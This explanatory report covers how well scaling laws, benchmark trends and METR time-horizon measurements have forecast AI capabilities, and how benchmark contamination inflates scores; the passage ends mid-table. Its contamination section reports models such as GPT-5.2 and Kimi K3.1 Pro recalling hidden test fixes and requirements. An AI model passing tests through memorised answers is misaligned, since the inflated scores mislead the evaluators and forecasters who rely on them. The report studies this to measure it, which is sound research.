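The large model gives the right answer twice the probability that the small model does, so its loss on that answer drops from 2.30 to 1.61. A forecaster looking only at that loss would expect a better score. But the probability of B has quadrupled, so the right answer's share stays at 40%, and the large model picks B. Its accuracy on this question falls from 1 to 0. If the large model misses 15 questions that the small model got right on a 100-question test, and gets ten right that the small model missed, accuracy falls by five points, even if the large model is more likely to produce the right answer to every question.

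A smoother metric doesn't necessarily help. The Brier score adds up the squared gaps between each option's share and its ideal value (1 for the right option, 0 for the others), so lower is better. Here it worsens from 0.48 to 0.60.

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues scored five model families on a dozen well-known benchmarks and measured how closely the result on each question tracked training compute. On ARC-Challenge, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when they used the log probability of the right answer. After the rescaling in step 2, only about 40% did. Converting the shares to Brier scores made little difference, but marking each answer right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

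They also found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together, perhaps because a better model learns what sort of answer a question calls for before it learns which one is correct. But for any given probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones varied by orders of magnitude. A forecaster could try to predict the probability of each wrong option on each question, but it is unclear whether those forecasts would be accurate enough.

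Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues argue that these fluctuations don't cancel out over a whole benchmark, because a shift between two wrong options matters only if one of them was close to overtaking the right answer. That seems too pessimistic for some tests, since Krajewski and colleagues predicted total accuracy on ARC-Challenge very closely. A benchmark's score can be predictable even when many of its questions aren't.

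### Are sudden jumps in ability real?

Breakthrough tasks are central to a long dispute about emergent abilities, which small models lack and larger ones seem to acquire suddenly. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an ability is emergent when models score at chance level up to a certain scale and well above chance beyond it. If such jumps are real, a developer can't predict them by extrapolating from small models' scores.

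In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of the jumps in benchmark scores come from all-or-nothing metrics. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the tester accepts it only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it passes with probability $p^{10}$.

| Chance of getting each token right | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
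|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.8% | 10.7% | 34.9% | 59.9% |

The top row rises steadily, while the bottom row seems to rise sharply after 70%. On a test of 100 questions, the first two models would often score zero. An ability can therefore look unpredictable on one metric and be predictable on another, though *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that this isn't an argument against using metrics like the one in the bottom row.

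That is only partly reassuring, because someone who needs working code wants to know how often the code will work, and a smooth substitute doesn't show that unless it can be reliably converted back to a pass rate. For this reason Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, kept the pass-or-fail metric and measured it more finely. Their method, PassUntil, has a model attempt a problem until it succeeds, up to 100,000 times. A model that first succeeds on its 20,000th attempt gets an estimated pass rate of 0.005%, where an ordinary test would almost certainly have recorded zero.

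One study trained models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters and used them to predict the pass rates of a model with 2.4 billion. Its best-known forecast was a pass rate of 5.987% on HumanEval, and the model achieved 5.990%. The other three forecasts made with the same method were too high by about 2%, 3% and 19% of the true rate. The largest miss was on Emoji Movie, a task that involves guessing films from emoji and that researchers often cite as emergent. Even that forecast was useful, given that the larger model succeeded at the task only about once in 400 attempts. However, the method doesn't suit multiple-choice tests, because lucky guesses hide small improvements.

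Even with finer measurement, some results were hard to predict. Hu, Liu and colleagues also tried eight tasks that ask a model to pick up an unusual rule from a few examples. On five of them, progress sped up as the models grew, so a scaling law fitted to the smaller models would have underestimated the larger ones. On the other three, the smallest models failed even after 100,000 attempts, which left gaps in the curves. Each task had only 20 test questions, so the exact shapes of the curves are uncertain.

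The ten-token example can't explain this acceleration. If an answer takes several steps and each improves according to the scaling law, the easy steps improve first and the hardest one then limits the model, so progress slows. Hu, Liu and colleagues suggest instead that a model may contain several mechanisms that can solve the same problem. A mechanism that is weak in small models but improves quickly could become the strongest in larger ones. This idea fits their curves well, but they fitted those curves after seeing the results and did not use the idea to forecast a new model.

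The best evidence for a real threshold comes from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same English and Chinese text, and tested them repeatedly during training on 12 sets of tasks. Scores on eight of these improved from the beginning. On the other four (MMLU, GSM8K, a Chinese version of GSM8K and the Chinese exam collection C-Eval), all three models' scores stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2, then rose. Models of different sizes followed the same curve of score against loss, which suggests that scores depended on loss rather than model size.

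Du and colleagues then repeated the comparison for MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score. Performance still began to improve at about the same loss. They also trained 28 smaller models on up to 500 billion tokens. These stayed close to chance on all four of the difficult sets, so a forecaster with only those models would have had no trend to extrapolate.

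This doesn't settle the matter, because the Brier score also depends on the wrong options. A model may get better at producing right answers well before it can tell them apart from the listed alternatives, as seems to have happened with Marin's Delphi models. The figure of 2.2 is also specific to one mixture of text and one way of splitting it into tokens, so other developers can't use it as is.

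*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when the same model is trained several times with different random seeds, some jumps persist as a split between runs that acquire the ability and runs that don't. Suppose 30% of runs at a certain size score 90 and the rest score 10. The average is 34, and it can rise smoothly as models grow because more runs succeed. But no single run scores near 34, so even an accurate curve for the average would badly mispredict the score of the one large model that a developer can afford to train.

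The two sides partly agree. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) notes that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo accepted that some genuine discontinuities could exist. A forecaster can find out which case applies by testing small models with a finer measure. If that measure is already improving, the forecaster can extrapolate from it, although the improvement may later speed up. If it is also flat, the small runs give little information about when the ability will appear.

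### When larger models do worse

Inverse scaling is harder to explain as an effect of coarse measurement, because scores clearly fall as models get larger. One example is Hindsight Neglect, a task from the Inverse Scaling Prize, which was a contest to find tasks with this pattern. It asks whether someone was right to take a bet, given the odds and what happened. Suppose Ann had a 90% chance of losing $50 and a 10% chance of winning $10, and she took the bet and won. The bet loses $44 on average, so she was wrong to take it even though she won.

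The prompt begins with several solved examples in which every good bet won and every bad bet lost, so a model can get them all right by looking only at the outcome. The test questions are ones where this shortcut gives the wrong answer. A weak model may not notice any pattern and may answer roughly at random. A somewhat better model can pick up the shortcut and do worse than random, while an even better one can work out the odds.

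GPT-4 broke the falling trend and got almost everything right. A forecast that extended the earlier trend would have predicted an even lower score, so it would have been wrong about both the level and the direction. OpenAI's models differed in their training as well as their size, so scale alone may not have caused the reversal. But the case shows that a falling trend is no safer to extrapolate than a rising one. Extrapolating is especially risky when a simple shortcut explains the fall, since a more capable model may stop using it.

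### How often should a forecaster expect failure?

Lourie and colleagues reported their 39% figure five months before Krajewski and colleagues reported forecasts that missed by only two points on average. The two results seem to conflict largely because the groups measured different things. Lourie and colleagues classified the shapes of curves and did not measure forecasting errors, so their result doesn't mean that 61% of forecasts fail. They also counted every breakthrough task as irregular because its scores follow an S-curve. The law that Krajewski and colleagues used can bend into an S, so it can fit some of those tasks.

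The later forecasts were also much easier to make, because they kept to one training recipe, 12 popular benchmarks and a short extrapolation. In the main test, every model was trained on 20 tokens of text per parameter. Krajewski and colleagues also left out runs that scored near chance, which is sensible because those scores are mostly noise. But this means that a breakthrough task enters the analysis only after its scores have begun to rise above chance, and the start of that rise is the hardest thing to predict.

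Even under these conditions, the right formula wasn't obvious. Krajewski and colleagues also tried a more flexible curve with a bend in it, which predicted better than their simple law on six of the 12 benchmarks. But its average error was slightly higher, at 2.5 points against 2.0, even though it had fitted the smaller runs more closely in a related comparison. How closely a formula fits finished runs is therefore a poor guide to how well it will forecast.

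The earlier study is also limited because it relied on data from two projects, which may share biases, and its 46 tasks weren't a random sample. Lourie and colleagues describe scaling laws as unreliable under current practice, but they expect that better methods might fix some of the problems. Krajewski and colleagues warn that collections of mixed tasks may still produce steps and reversals.

The 39% figure is more relevant to someone who picks a task without having seen how models do on it. A forecaster who has already watched scores climb above chance, and wants to predict the score of a somewhat larger run of the same recipe, can reasonably hope for an error of a few points. A margin of error also makes a forecast more useful. Hu, Pan and colleagues had their network give a range that should contain the true score 80% of the time, and it did so 77.6% of the time. Developers can use these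 ranges to see which tasks the network can't predict well.

### Curves for reinforcement learning

Predictions about reinforcement learning also succeed in some cases and fail in others. Khatri and colleagues tested their S-curve on problems held out from the training collection. Cheng, Huang and colleagues tested it on outside benchmarks in maths, coding and planning in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026). They trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 48,000 maths problems, and another on the same problems plus 5,000 coding ones. They fitted curves to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute.

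The forecasts were close to the actual scores on the maths benchmarks but much less reliable on coding and planning. Even a short extrapolation, to twice the compute, was enough to reveal these differences between domains, which a test on held-out maths problems could not have shown. The average score across benchmarks was steadier than the individual scores.

Cheng and colleagues also compared the S-curve with a simpler law, in which each doubling of compute adds the same number of points. Over the first 200 steps, the two were often almost indistinguishable. After that, the model trained only on maths followed the simpler law more closely. The model also trained on code began to level off, so the S-curve predicted its scores better and the simpler law's predictions were too high. The early scores did not clearly show which law to use, and adding about a tenth more training problems changed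 which one fit better.

The ceilings of the S-curves show how little we can learn about some tasks from early scores. Cheng and colleagues fitted each curve twice, measuring compute once in GPU-hours and once in training steps. These are the ceilings for the model trained on maths and code.

| Benchmark | Domain | Ceiling from GPU-hours | Ceiling from steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Maths | 90.4% | 90.9% |
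| AIME 2024 | Maths | 46.6% | 45.8% |
| AIME 2025 | Maths | 35.8% | 36.2% |
| ACPBench | Planning | 76.2% | 74.0% |
| LiveCodeBench | Coding | 48.5% | 38.0% |

The maths ceilings barely depend on how compute is measured, but the coding ceiling changes by more than ten points depending on the measure. For the model trained only on maths, the coding curve was even less informative. Its fitted ceiling was 100%, the highest value the fit allowed, and its halfway point was at about 20,000 steps, a hundred times further than the data extended.

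## How well have score trends over time forecast later models?

Most forecasts that extended a benchmark trend over several years have turned out too low. Extrapolating across time is harder than extrapolating across scale because a forecaster can't keep the training recipe fixed. Models released two years from now will use methods that nobody has published yet, and the forecaster has to allow for them.

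### Exams and Olympiads

In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best scores AI would reach on four benchmarks each June from 2022 to 2025. The forecasters competed for prize money on the platform Hypermind. Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) compares their forecasts for June 2022 with the results.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
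|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition maths problems | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something-Something v2 | Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial version | Sorting pictures that someone has altered to mislead the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The best MATH score was 6.9% when the forecasters started, and they predicted that it would almost double within a year. They didn't expect a score of about 50% until 2025, but Google's Minerva model reached it three years earlier. Two of the four results fell outside the ranges that the forecasters had thought 90% likely to contain them. The forecasters were too optimistic about the altered pictures, so they didn't underestimate progress on everything.

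AI also did better than forecast at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a six-problem contest for school students. In *IMO Challenge Bet with Eliezer* (2022), the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave AI about an 8% chance of winning gold by 2025, while Eliezer Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. One event can't show that 8% was a bad estimate, because things with an 8% chance sometimes happen. The result favours Yudkowsky's 16% over Christiano's 8% by only a factor of two.

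A larger set of forecasts also underestimated progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. The superforecasters gave Olympiad gold by 2025 a 2.3% chance, and the experts gave it 8.6%. Across four AI benchmark questions, including ones on MATH and MMLU, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. But the same few advances in language models drove all four results, so the four misses aren't independent.

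Forecasters are calibrated if events they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models largely drafted, concludes that the field has too few forecasts with known outcomes to tell whether its forecasters are calibrated.

### Why a single benchmark's trend bends

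Scores can't go below 0% or above 100%, so even perfectly steady progress produces a curve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes a model's score with

$$\text{score} = \sigma(\alpha(C - D)), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where $C$ is the model's capability, $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly scores climb. When capability equals difficulty, the score is 50%. Suppose capability rises by 0.55 units every year, the pace that the paper estimates for leading models, and take an invented benchmark with $\alpha = 5$.

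| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability minus difficulty | -1.10 | -0.55 | 0 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| Score | 0.4% | 6.0% | 50.0% | 94.0% | 99.6% |

A straight line through the first two years predicts 11.6% in year 3, but the actual score is 50%. Something very close to this happened with MATH, although nothing sped up in this example. A line through years 2 and 3 happens to predict year 4 correctly but predicts 138% for year 5. A forecaster who knew $\alpha$ and $D$ could avoid both errors. Early on, though, nearly all the scores lie on the flat part of the curve, where many different values of $\alpha$ and $D$ fit about equally well. There is no trend to extend if every model scores near zero, as on ARC-AGI-3 when it came out in March 2026.

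Benchmark scores often have a narrower range than 0% to 100%, because guessing raises the minimum and mistakes in the answer key can keep even a perfect model below 100%. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, so measuring a five-year trend requires joining several tests.

Joining scores from an old test and its successor into one trend is also risky. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared six models' scores on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. A gap of 10 percentage points between two models on MMLU corresponded to a gap of about 13 points on MMLU-Pro. But the gaps were almost the same size on both tests when Costa converted the scores to log odds, the logarithm of the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Whether progress seems to speed up when the test changes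 can therefore depend on the units, and six models are too few to settle which units are right.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon has no fixed maximum, so it can keep rising after percentage scores have levelled off. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) calculated it from 170 tasks. These range from picking out a file type, which takes a few seconds, to machine learning projects that take a skilled person eight hours or more.

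1. Professionals with relevant experience attempt the tasks. The geometric mean of the successful attempts' times becomes the task's length. For 21 tasks without such times, METR's researchers estimated the length themselves.
2. Each model attempts each task about eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure.
3. METR fits a curve to each model's results and reads off the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

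The curve is

$$p = \sigma(\beta(\log h - \log t)),$$

where $p$ is the chance of success on a task of length $t$, $h$ is the model's time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If $\beta = 1$ and the logarithms are natural, this simplifies to $p = h/(h+t)$. A model with a one-hour horizon would then succeed at 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Real models are similar or slightly worse, since Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon for 80% success was four to six times shorter than the one for 50%. A one-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can be trusted with an hour's work, or that it works for an hour.

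Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. Horizons rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, doubling about every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days).

They trusted this rate more than any single horizon. If the tasks suit AI unusually well, every model's horizon rises together, which moves the line up without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data with more allowance for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An untested possibility is that METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest professionals, which would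 make those tasks look too short and could change the slope as well.

### Did the seven-month trend hold?

The best model in March 2025 had a time horizon of about one hour. Doubling every seven months for the next 20 months would give

$$1 \text{ hour} \times 2^{20/7} \approx 7 \text{ hours}$$

by November 2026. That month Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. The forecast was too low by a factor of almost four, or nearly two doublings.

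The result depends heavily on which past trend the forecaster extends. Kwa and colleagues' paper contains several candidates.

| Doubling time | Basis | Forecast for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 240 days | Slow end of the 95% interval | 6 hours |
| 207 days | All leading models since 2019 | 8 hours |
| 166 days | Fast end of the 95% interval | 13 hours |
| 143 days | 2024 models only | 19 hours |
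| 70 days | A different coding test, SWE-bench Verified | Over 400 hours |

The confidence interval ran only from 6 to 13 hours because it covers uncertainty about the past rate but not a change in that rate. The trend across the 2024 models gave a better forecast. But those models were a small sample at the time, and someone who always trusted the latest and fastest trend could have forecast 400 hours.

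The comparison with 27 hours isn't like for like because METR changed the tasks. According to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), the original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, and models could already do many of them. In January 2026, METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November 2026 update added much longer and more open-ended tasks.

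Costa estimated the effect of the January revision from seven models that METR had measured on both versions. Each doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, with a 95% interval of 1.02 to 1.39. At that ratio, a seven-month doubling time would become 5.8 months even if the models had improved no faster. The harder tasks in the November update could have the opposite effect, in which case 27 hours would be too low by the old standard. The trend was clearly faster than the forecast, but because of these changes nobody can say exactly how much faster.

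Kinniment and colleagues put the newer doubling time at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth each year. At that rate, a one-hour horizon in March 2025 would have grown to 47 hours by November 2026, so the new rate can't hold for the whole period unless some of the growth doesn't show up because the tasks changed.

Some doublings of the time horizon may also be harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how difficult 228 tasks were for 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with human time. Tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. Going from a three-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Since the best models had passed 30 minutes before March 2025, easy doublings don't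 explain why they later beat the forecast.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Some short-term forecasts were too high. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) had seen reasonably good arguments that time horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Progress had sped up, with the horizon doubling about every 135 days in 2025 compared with 185 in 2024, but without the large jump that greatly expanded reinforcement learning might have brought. In the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a commenter noted that the scenario *AI 2027* had required a score of 85% on SWE-bench by the end of August, when the best model scored about 75%.

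The 2026 forecasts are harder to judge. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a January forecast of a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than 40. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours. In February Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and Cotra raised the year-end guess to more than 100 hours.

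Cotra's original guess of 24 hours was much closer than the revised guess of 100 to the 27 hours METR measured. But the revised guess was about the kind of software tasks in METR's older suite, and METR measured the 27 hours on harder tasks. Cotra had expected this problem, doubting that METR could keep making similar tasks that were long enough. The old suite had only 19 software tasks that took people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. The 95% confidence interval for its time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Time horizons have no upper limit in theory, but in practice they saturate when the test runs out of long tasks.

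A forecast of slower growth hasn't come true so far. Early in 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x year* reported that time horizons were growing tenfold a year. It forecast that this growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of companies' computing budgets and could no longer expand so quickly. In November the pace was about the same.

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

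Another way to get a long trend is to combine many short ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fits the S-curve above to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, finding the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the scores. The fit can compare GPT-2 with GPT-5 even if they never took the same test, as long as other models link their tests. It uses neither release dates nor training compute, so the nearly straight-line rise in the leading models' capabilities over time isn't built into the method.

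They tested the scale on METR's time horizons, which had not been used to fit it. Using about 60% of the models that had horizons, they fitted a line from capability to the logarithm of the horizon, then used it to predict the horizons of the rest. The predictions had an $R^2$ of 0.85, meaning they accounted for about 85% of the variation. Predictions from scores on GPQA Diamond, a hard subset of GPQA, had an $R^2$ of 0.75, and the median for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. This is good evidence for the joined scale, but a high $R^2$ is easier to get because capability and horizons both rise from year to year. The scale also reproduces benchmark scores well, with an average $R^2$ of 0.81 on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, but matching those scores isn't a forecast because they helped to fit the curves.

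The scale did fairly well when the researchers tested it on past data. A line fitted to the leading models up to September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year. Every model that set a new high after October 2024 was a reasoning model, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, and the earlier data contained no sign of how much this training would help.

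Its forward forecast also looks accurate after a year. Capability growth of 0.55 units a year corresponds to horizons growing 7.6-fold a year. Applied to GPT-5's measured horizon in August 2025, that rate gives about 30 hours by November 2026, close to the 27 hours METR reported. Some of this agreement may be luck, because the tasks changed. The same trend gives a horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, with a 95% range of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

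The joined scale is less useful for predicting scores on a particular new benchmark. Few models do well on the newest benchmarks, so the fit probably overestimates how hard those benchmarks are, which makes forecasts of later scores too low. A single capability number also doesn't capture specialisation. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench.

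### Is the growth exponential?

Points that fit an exponential can also fit the early part of an S-curve. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models and found that growth had stopped accelerating on June 6, 2025. The S-curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

That comparison favours the S-curve, as Ge and colleagues partly acknowledge. They fitted their curve by minimising errors in the horizons themselves, so the few longest horizons mattered most. METR fitted the logarithms of the horizons, which gives a 10% error the same weight at two seconds as at two hours. The S-curve also has an extra parameter, and Ge and colleagues tested both curves only on the data used to fit them.

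Later models have ruled out that curve as a forecast. An S-curve is halfway to its ceiling when it stops accelerating. This one stopped accelerating in mid-2025, when the best models had horizons between one and a half and two hours, so its ceiling must have been around three or four hours. Claude Opus 4.5 already had a horizon of about five hours by January 2026, the month before the paper came out.

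Ge and colleagues' more general argument is harder to dismiss. They treat a model's horizon as the product of its basic ability and a boost from reasoning, each following its own S-curve. Reasoning can still be rising fast when basic ability levels off, so the product can look exponential for a while even though neither part can grow forever. In their fit, basic ability stopped accelerating in November 2024 and reasoning would do so in June 2026. After that, only another breakthrough could keep exponential growth going. They didn't offer this as a firm forecast, and they considered continued exponential growth plausible too.

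Progress showed no sign of slowing by November 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which uses the joined-scale method. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of this speedup to AI helping with the research, which could be the kind of new driver that Ge and colleagues said the trend would need. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached its conclusions.

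The estimate also changed what forecasters expect. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that if METR is right, AI is speeding up research five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. That scenario was too optimistic about SWE-bench in 2025.

### How much of the evidence is independent?

In an audit, Costa tried to forecast AI milestones from public records up to August 12, 2026, but found too little overlapping data. Only seven of the 62 AI systems in the sample had both a published estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. Most of the closed systems had no compute estimate, and none of the 35 open-weight systems had a horizon. Forecasters therefore can't easily tell whether horizons grow because of compute, better methods or something else, so they can't tell what would happen to horizons if compute stopped growing.

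METR was also the source of 52 of the 71 quantitative results, or 73%. These results share tasks and methods, so they are much weaker evidence than 52 results from separate groups would be. Costa picked the sample by hand, and another sample would give a different percentage. But the later evidence against a plateau also comes from sources that depend on METR. Kinniment and colleagues work there, ErnestScribbler reanalysed its data, and Lifland and colleagues changed their forecast because of its report on Anthropic, so agreement among these sources is weaker evidence than it seems.

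*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that the length of tasks OpenAI's models could complete at 80% reliability in the company's internal work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. Naam estimated the benchmark horizons for these models from their scores on Epoch's index, so part of the gap could come from that conversion, and four months is a short time to measure a trend.

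## What happens when models have trained on the test or its format?

Some of the yearly rise in benchmark scores comes from models having trained on the test or its format. Contamination means the training data contained test questions or their answers, so a model can recall an answer instead of working it out. Task familiarity means the model has practiced the test's format or kind of question without having seen the questions themselves. Either can raise a score without making the model better at new tasks, in which case a forecast based on that score is too high.

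Changing the questions tends to lower a model's score whether it trained on the test itself or on the test's format, so a drop doesn't show which is responsible. According to *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), it is stronger evidence of contamination when a model writes out test questions word for word that appear nowhere in its input.

### How memorised answers raise a score

Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 30% of a test's questions and has the skill to solve half of the others. Its score is

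$$0.30 + 0.70 \times 0.50 = 0.65.$$

A forecaster who expects 65% on fresh questions will be 15 points too high. More generally, if $m$ is the share of questions memorised and $s$ is the model's true skill, then

$$\text{score} = m + (1-m)s, \qquad \text{score} - s = m(1-s).$$

Memorising the same 30% adds 15 points to the score of a model with a skill of 50% but only three points to that of a model with a skill of 90%, which would have got most of those questions right anyway. The formula assumes that the memorised questions are no easier or harder than the rest and that the model always recalls them correctly. In practice, a model may not remember a question it saw in training.

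Contamination can also make scores rise steadily while skill stays the same. If models can solve 50% of the questions they haven't memorised, and the memorised share of the test grows from 0% to 10%, 20% and 30% over four years, scores rise from 50% to 55%, 60% and 65%. A straight line through those scores predicts 70% in the fifth year, but that year's model would still solve only half of a fresh set of questions. In an extreme case, *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) deliberately overfitted a small GPT-2 model to public test sets, including ones on medicine and law. The model got strong leaderboard scores but had no meaningful ability to generalise.

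### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a coding benchmark that OpenAI released in August 2024 and that developers widely used to report progress. Its 500 problems come from 12 open-source Python projects. Each is based on an issue, a report of a bug or missing feature, that a human programmer later fixed. The model gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and has to change the code to fix the issue. The changed code has to pass a set of tests that the model doesn't see. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed, while others already passed and check that the model hasn't broken anything.

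OpenAI chose the 500 problems from 1,699 in the original SWE-bench, with three programmers reviewing each one. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives an earlier estimate that 5% to 10% of the chosen problems still had errors. When Epoch runs the benchmark, it deletes each project's later history so that a model can't look up the human fix, but a model could still reproduce a fix it memorized in training.

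By February 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

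| Flaw | Share of the 138 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests too narrow: they reject correct code that differs in some detail | 35.5% | The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue doesn't mention |
| Tests too wide: they check for things the issue doesn't ask for | 18.8% | The human fix dealt with three bugs and the tests cover all three, but the issue describes only one |
| Other | 5.1% | |

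The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only problems that were hard for a strong model. But the 82 flawed problems are 16.4% of the 500, so a model that solved only the other 418 would score 83.6%. To reach the 85% that *AI 2027* expected by August 2025, a model would also have had to pass at least seven of the flawed problems.

OpenAI began to suspect contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests require a new parameter, `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1, a detail from the project's release notes. The 31 problems are worth 6.2 points on the benchmark, about as much as the best score had risen in six months.

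This example shows why exposure helps so much on underspecified problems. A good programmer who had never seen the later code could fix the bug and still fail, because the issue doesn't give the name that the tests require. Without exposure, a model would need a lucky guess as well as skill, whereas skill alone can be enough on a well-specified problem. Since most of the hard problems in the audit had flaws, further gains on the benchmark depended increasingly on exposure.

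To measure how widespread the contamination was, OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three other models about every problem. GPT-5 had the problem's description, the human fix and the tests, and 15 turns to draw out details that the other model had memorized. One judge model rated what each reply revealed, and another checked the worst cases to make sure that GPT-5's prompts hadn't given too much away.

- GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for one problem from a short piece of its description.
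- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word from code that a fix had removed.
- Gemini 3 Flash, given little more than a problem's ID, reproduced details of its description and the fix, including line numbers.

So all three models had seen at least some of the problems and solutions in training. But OpenAI doesn't say how many problems each model could recall, or what the models would have scored without them, so the audit doesn't show how much contamination raised any score. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which was later audited too. The same probing found fewer and milder cases of contamination in SWE-bench Pro, and no model could reproduce a complete fix.

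A newer case resembles `edit_only`. One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark for AI agents, is to harmonise a tune in the style of Bach. When researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it included the four vocal ranges that the hidden tests check, although the task gives none. Harmony textbooks give similar ranges, so this could be general knowledge. But *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also reports that the model stated hidden requirements while solving 9 of 63 tasks, up from 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi K3. General knowledge is a less likely explanation for that increase.

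### Fresh copies of old tests

A direct way to measure the effect is to write a new test as similar as possible to the old one and compare scores. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K, the school maths benchmark, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They paid people to write new problems without help from language models, and kept 1,205 of the problems as GSM1k.

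This comparison works only if the two tests are equally hard. When people saw four GSM8K problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. People given 15 minutes solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems or 4.4 new ones. Two language models that predate GSM8K also scored about the same on both tests, though they solved so few problems that this check is weak.

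| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 |
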